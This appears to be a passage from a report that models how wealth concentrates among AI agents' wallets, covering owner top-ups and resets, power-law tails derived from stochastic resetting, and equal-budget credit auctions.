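The platform changed several rules between the two dates. On 19 October it replaced daily tax bands of 0%, 50%, 95% and 98% with bands of 25%, 50% and 75%. Two days later it raised the rewards for merging and rebuilding lines of reasoning, and changed how agents choose their next action. These changes came so close together that no one can say which of them caused the fall, or whether any did. The paper's first author built and runs the platform, and the snapshots behind the two top-four figures are not in the public archive.

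The fall in concentration after the tax cut for the highest earners is not evidence for the Bouchaud-Mézard model, in which such a cut would be expected to increase inequality if the revenue is shared out. The score also depends heavily on how others respond to an agent's work. One agent scored 20,141 with 33,952 steps, while another scored 7,782 with eight. If agents prefer to continue steps that are already popular, preferential attachment would be a better description than random returns on wealth. Researchers could test this by measuring whether steps with more continuations gain new ones faster.

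Any such test would have to use the credits that agents actually received, because the published rules were incomplete. AITRAP announced a tenfold reward for continuing long chains of reasoning, but only 36 of the 354 continuations that met the four known conditions earned it. One reason was an unannounced requirement that another agent also build on the new step. Income or tax rates taken from the announcement would therefore have been wrong for the model.

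## Wallets that owners refill, empty and copy

In the Bouchaud-Mézard model, agents keep their winnings forever. A deployed AI agent spends from a wallet that its owner can refill or empty at any time, so the owner's budget policy may affect the balance more than returns or trade do.

### How owners fund agents

Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* advises companies to give each agent a small working budget and top it up on a schedule. The agent never holds the key to its wallet. Fireblocks, which safeguards digital assets for businesses, signs each payment at the agent's request, so the agent can't spend more than its balance between top-ups. Fireblocks compares a company's agents to a set of corporate cards.

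Only the owner of a Coinbase agent wallet can add money, transfer it out or change the spending limits, and the agent can only pay for x402 services. Circle lets owners cap transfers per transaction, day, week and month. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a spending permission that expires after a set time and can have a spending limit, so an agent with such a permission has no wealth of its own to carry forward.

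Owners can also collect what their agents earn. Ampersend's *Configure agent* describes a feature that sends the excess to an address the owner chose once an agent's balance passes a threshold. *Agent Configuration*, an older guide to the same product, also describes automatic top-ups from the owner's main account. Sales revenue may never reach the agent's wallet because, according to Coinbase's *Quickstart for sellers*, sellers can name any receiving address, including the owner's personal Coinbase account.

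If an agent spends from its wallet but earns nothing, its balance falls until the owner tops it up. If many owners refill wallets to $50 every week, on different days, and the agents spend at a steady rate, balances are spread evenly between zero and $50. Their Gini coefficient is 0.33, and the distribution has no tail.

Deposit data suggest that repeat funding is common. Grigera Naón reports Chainalysis's finding that around 90% of qualifying active x402 wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier. If deposits arrived at random at a constant rate, these figures would imply an average wait of 13 days, down from 24. Owners also put new wallets to use much sooner. In late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was only 18 minutes. Money spent that quickly has little time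 to earn returns, although a first payment may use only a small part of the deposit.

These figures cover deposits but not withdrawals, and many of the wallets may not belong to AI agents. Of the x402 payments left after screening, Hodge attributed at most 7.5% to agents. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that wallets using x402 held 26 different tokens on average, while other wallets on Base held 4. A balance held only in USDC has no random returns, but one spread over other tokens gains or loses a percentage of its value as their prices change.

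### A power law without trade

Resetting balances can produce a power law even if agents never trade. Suppose the logarithm of an agent's wealth drifts at a rate m with noise σ², and the owner resets the wallet to a budget B at random moments, at an average rate r. Let x be ln(W/B) and p(x) its density. Above the budget, the density stops changing when

σ² p″ − m p′ − r p = 0

The first term describes the spreading due to random returns, the second the drift, and the third the wallets that owners reset. A density proportional to e^(−αx) solves the equation if

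σ²α² + mα − r = 0

The share of wallets holding more than W then falls as W^(−α), so α is a tail exponent like μ, but it depends on the reset rate instead of trade.

With m = 0, σ² = 0.01 per day and a reset every 30 days on average, α is √(r/σ²), or 1.83. Half of the wallets hold more than the budget, and one in 134 holds more than ten times the budget. The Gini coefficient is 0.44 and the top 1% hold 13% of the money. The Bouchaud-Mézard model gives 0.50 and 14% at μ = 2, so a researcher could easily mistake one process for the other.

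Research on incomes contains the same result. *Income inequality and mobility in geometric Brownian motion with stochastic resetting* (Stojkoski, Jolakoski and colleagues, 2021) treats a reset as a worker leaving the job market and being replaced by another who begins at a starting income. Its formula for the exponent matches the one above once its noise convention is converted. The paper approximates the Gini by the Pareto formula 1/(2α − 1), which would give 0.38 here. That is too low because the formula leaves out the half of the wallets below the budget.

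Manrubia and Zanette (1999), in *Stochastic multiplicative processes with reset events*, solved the version in rounds. If each round either resets the balance with probability q or multiplies it by a random factor A, the exponent satisfies

(1 − q)⟨A^α⟩ = 1

Their simulations matched this over six to nine powers of ten.

Returns don't have to be random to produce a power-law tail. *Fat Tails and Black Swans* (2021) considers a quantity that grows by the same factor every round until it is reset. With 10% growth per round, its formula gives a tail exponent of 1.34 if the chance of a reset is 12% per round, and 0.87 if it is 8%. The richest agents are those that have gone longest without a reset. The tail disappears if balances shrink between resets.

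Growth could matter more than noise for successful agents. In Pan and colleagues' 30-day business simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol roughly doubled its money. If copies kept growing at that rate regardless of size, and owners reset them every 30 days on average, α would be about 1.3. With resets every 45 days, it would be 0.9.

The exponent falls below 1 when the reset rate r is smaller than m + σ², the growth rate of average wealth without resets. *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting* (Stojkoski, Sandev and colleagues, 2021) calls this the frozen state. Average wealth keeps growing, and a few wallets that have not been reset come to hold most of the money, even if all wallets started with the same amount. With m = 0 and σ² = 0.01 per day, this happens when the average time between resets exceeds 100 days.

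### Schedules, floors and caps

The formula for α assumes that resets come at random times and restore the budget exactly. Owners' actual policies differ, sometimes with large effects on the tail.

Resetting wallets on a fixed schedule removes the power law. If owners in the example reset every wallet after exactly 30 days, one wallet in 680 holds more than ten times its budget just before the reset, and only one in 700 million holds more than a hundred times. With random resets, one in 9,000 holds more than a hundred times its budget. Those wallets have gone an average of about 156 days without a reset, which can't happen on a 30-day schedule.

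Topping up low balances does not reduce high ones. Suppose an owner tops up a wallet to a fixed budget whenever its balance falls below that amount, and never withdraws money. The tail exponent α is then −m/σ², where m is the average daily change in the logarithm of wealth before top-ups. A stable distribution exists only if m is negative, meaning that balances would tend to shrink without top-ups. If spending and returns together give m = −0.015 and σ² = 0.01, α is 1.5. If m is zero or positive, inequality keeps growing despite the top-ups. Chainalysis's data on deposits therefore don't show whether owners limit the largest balances.

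If, on top of the random monthly resets, owners sweep any wallet that reaches ten times its budget back down to the budget, the share of the top 1% falls from 13% to about 5.5%, and the Gini falls from 0.44 to 0.37. A sample of smaller balances could still look like part of a power law, so a researcher needs to know the sweep threshold before extrapolating to larger ones.

A spending limit without a sweep has the opposite effect. An example in Circle's documentation sets a limit of $5,000 a month, which is half the balance of an agent with $10,000 but only 0.5% of the balance of one with $1 million. In the Bouchaud-Mézard model, μ depends on the share of their wealth that the richest agents spend, so such a limit would push μ towards 1.

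If agents whose wallets are reset also spend a share J of their wealth on one another, m − J replaces m in the equation for α, as long as the average balance is steady. Spending 1% a day raises α in the original example from 1.83 to 2.39. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* derives the case without noise, where α = r/(m − J) if m is greater than J. If m is greater than r, average wealth grows and α becomes r/(r − J), provided that r is greater than J. This value is always above 1, so trade prevents the frozen state among identical agents.

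Researchers could separate the two mechanisms by changing how often owners reset balances. Without trade or drift, resetting four times as often doubles α. A platform could run this test with simulated money before fitting J and σ² to deployed wallets.

### One owner, many wallets

An owner can run any number of agents. In x402, a wallet serves as the identity of the buyer, who doesn't have to create an account, according to x402's documentation. Fireblocks recommends a separate wallet for each agent or each team's agents, so that an attacker who takes over one can't reach the others' money. Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab expects each person could have five or ten agents, as MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* reports.

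Wealth can therefore be equal among agents but concentrated among owners. Suppose 1,000 agents have $50 each. One company owns 900 of them and 100 people own one each. The Gini coefficient is zero among agents and 0.89 among owners. Payment records can hide concentration in the same way. Three operators accounted for more x402 payments than was apparent from their many separate wallets.

Copies also protect an owner from bad luck. Suppose an owner runs n copies with independent returns and evens out their balances every day, moving money from winners to losers. The logarithm of the owner's wealth then grows at a typical rate of

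m + σ²(1 − 1/n)

whereas an owner with a single agent gets only m. The exchange that limits inequality in the Bouchaud-Mézard model takes place inside the owner's treasury.

If σ² is 0.01 per day and all owners start with equal wealth, an owner with very many copies keeps pace with the average. After 100 days, the median single-agent owner has 37% of the average, and only 24% of single-agent owners are richer than the large owner. The large owner has this advantage without a better model or a higher expected return. If copies make the same mistakes, the advantage is smaller, and a correlation of ρ between their returns reduces the gain from running many copies to (1 − ρ)σ².

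### Money that leaves for suppliers

Agents spend much of their money on model calls and computing from companies, so that money leaves the population of agents and owners have to replace it. In Chen and colleagues' financial research tests, running the models made up at least 58% of the cost of every configuration.

Suppose 10,000 agents have $50 each and spend $20 a day on model calls, and their owners replace the money daily. The agents together never hold more than $500,000, but their suppliers receive $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. Money concentrates at these companies, which a study of agents' wallets would leave out, even if the agents' balances stay equal.

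Without refills, paying a fixed percentage of every agent's balance to outside suppliers leaves relative wealth unchanged. When owners reset wallets to a fixed dollar budget, this spending lowers m and makes the tail lighter, just as trade among agents does, because a richer agent pays suppliers more but the next reset restores only the standard budget.

In July 2026, Raskar described AI as being in its "mainframe era", with computing power centralised in large data centres. Tomašev and colleagues also call the present distribution of computing resources far from uniform. Neither source measures how much of the world's AI computing power each company owns. Raskar expects falling costs to move AI onto personal machines, as computing moved from mainframes to personal computers. The agents' owners would then pay for hardware and electricity instead of model calls, but this money would also leave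 the agents' wallets.

### Auctions with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues base their proposal for equal budgets on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Each user's agent receives the same amount of a virtual currency and bids on shared resources such as computing power. Bids reflect how much the users want each resource, so demand sets the prices. The result is fair by Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would prefer another user's resources and unspent currency to their own.

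Agents could also pay one another to give way. In one of the paper's examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One accepts a less suitable option in return for currency, which it can spend later on a more important request.

Currency earned this way doesn't compound, because the payment depends on the value of the concession, not the agent's balance. Compounding could begin if agents used the computing power they won to earn more currency, then bid for more computing power. In that case, an allocation that passed the envy test at the end of one auction could later fail it.

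Tomašev and colleagues mention that credits could be "released and refreshed" from time to time. How often credits are refreshed affects the tail more than whether budgets are equal. Manrubia and Zanette varied the values to which balances were reset, and the tail's exponent didn't change, even when half the resets went to 1 and half to 100. Unequal budgets would still make the rest of the distribution more unequal.

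The table shows the effect of equal budgets if returns compound with m = 0 and σ² = 0.01 per day and agents don't trade. The first five rows give long-run values for a very large population in which resets happen at random times and remove any winnings.

| Average time between resets | Tail exponent α | Gini coefficient | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 0.08 | 1.6% |
| 7 days | 3.8 | 0.20 | 3.6% |
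| 30 days | 1.83 | 0.44 | 13% |
| 60 days | 1.29 | 0.68 | 37% |
| 90 days | 1.05 | 0.92 | 80% |
| No resets, after 100 days | No power law | 0.68 | 18% |
| No resets, after a year | No power law | 0.94 | 65% |

A platform could also let credits expire gradually. Suppose a share e of every balance expires each day and the platform issues the same total again in equal amounts. Agent i's balance then follows

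dW_i/dt = η_i(t) W_i + e(W̄ − W_i)

This is the mean-field Bouchaud-Mézard equation with e in place of J, so the tail exponent is 1 + e/σ². If 2% of credits expire each day and σ² is 0.01, the exponent is 3 and the Gini is 0.375. The platform would be levying a capital tax and redistributing all of it. If old credits never expired and balances kept growing, a fixed amount of new credits would soon be too small to matter.

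Frequent resets also limit what a better agent can accumulate. Suppose one agent's daily return is one percentage point higher than the others'. With monthly resets, its average balance is 2.5 times the budget, compared with 1.4 times for the others. With weekly resets, the figures are 1.16 and 1.08. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may also bid more effectively and make better use of what they buy. Resets don't remove that advantage, and people without agents would get nothing unless the platform provided for them separately.

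Equal budgets per agent would also reward owners for creating more agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring an agent's controller to prove that they are a unique human before receiving an allocation. Some systems for proving this check a person's connections to other verified people, and others scan the iris. The requirement would make budgets equal per person, but it wouldn't settle how to treat companies, which need agents too.

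Resetting agents slows the growth of total wealth if some agents earn more than others. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "price of fairness" for the welfare lost by requiring a fair allocation. Bernard's thesis gives a formula for one such loss in a large population with normally distributed mean returns and little trade. If the best agent's mean return is two percentage points a day above the average, resetting each agent only once in 10,000 days lowers the growth of total wealth by about 0.2 percentage points a day. The loss is so large because the best agents need a long uninterrupted run before they hold enough money to affect the total.
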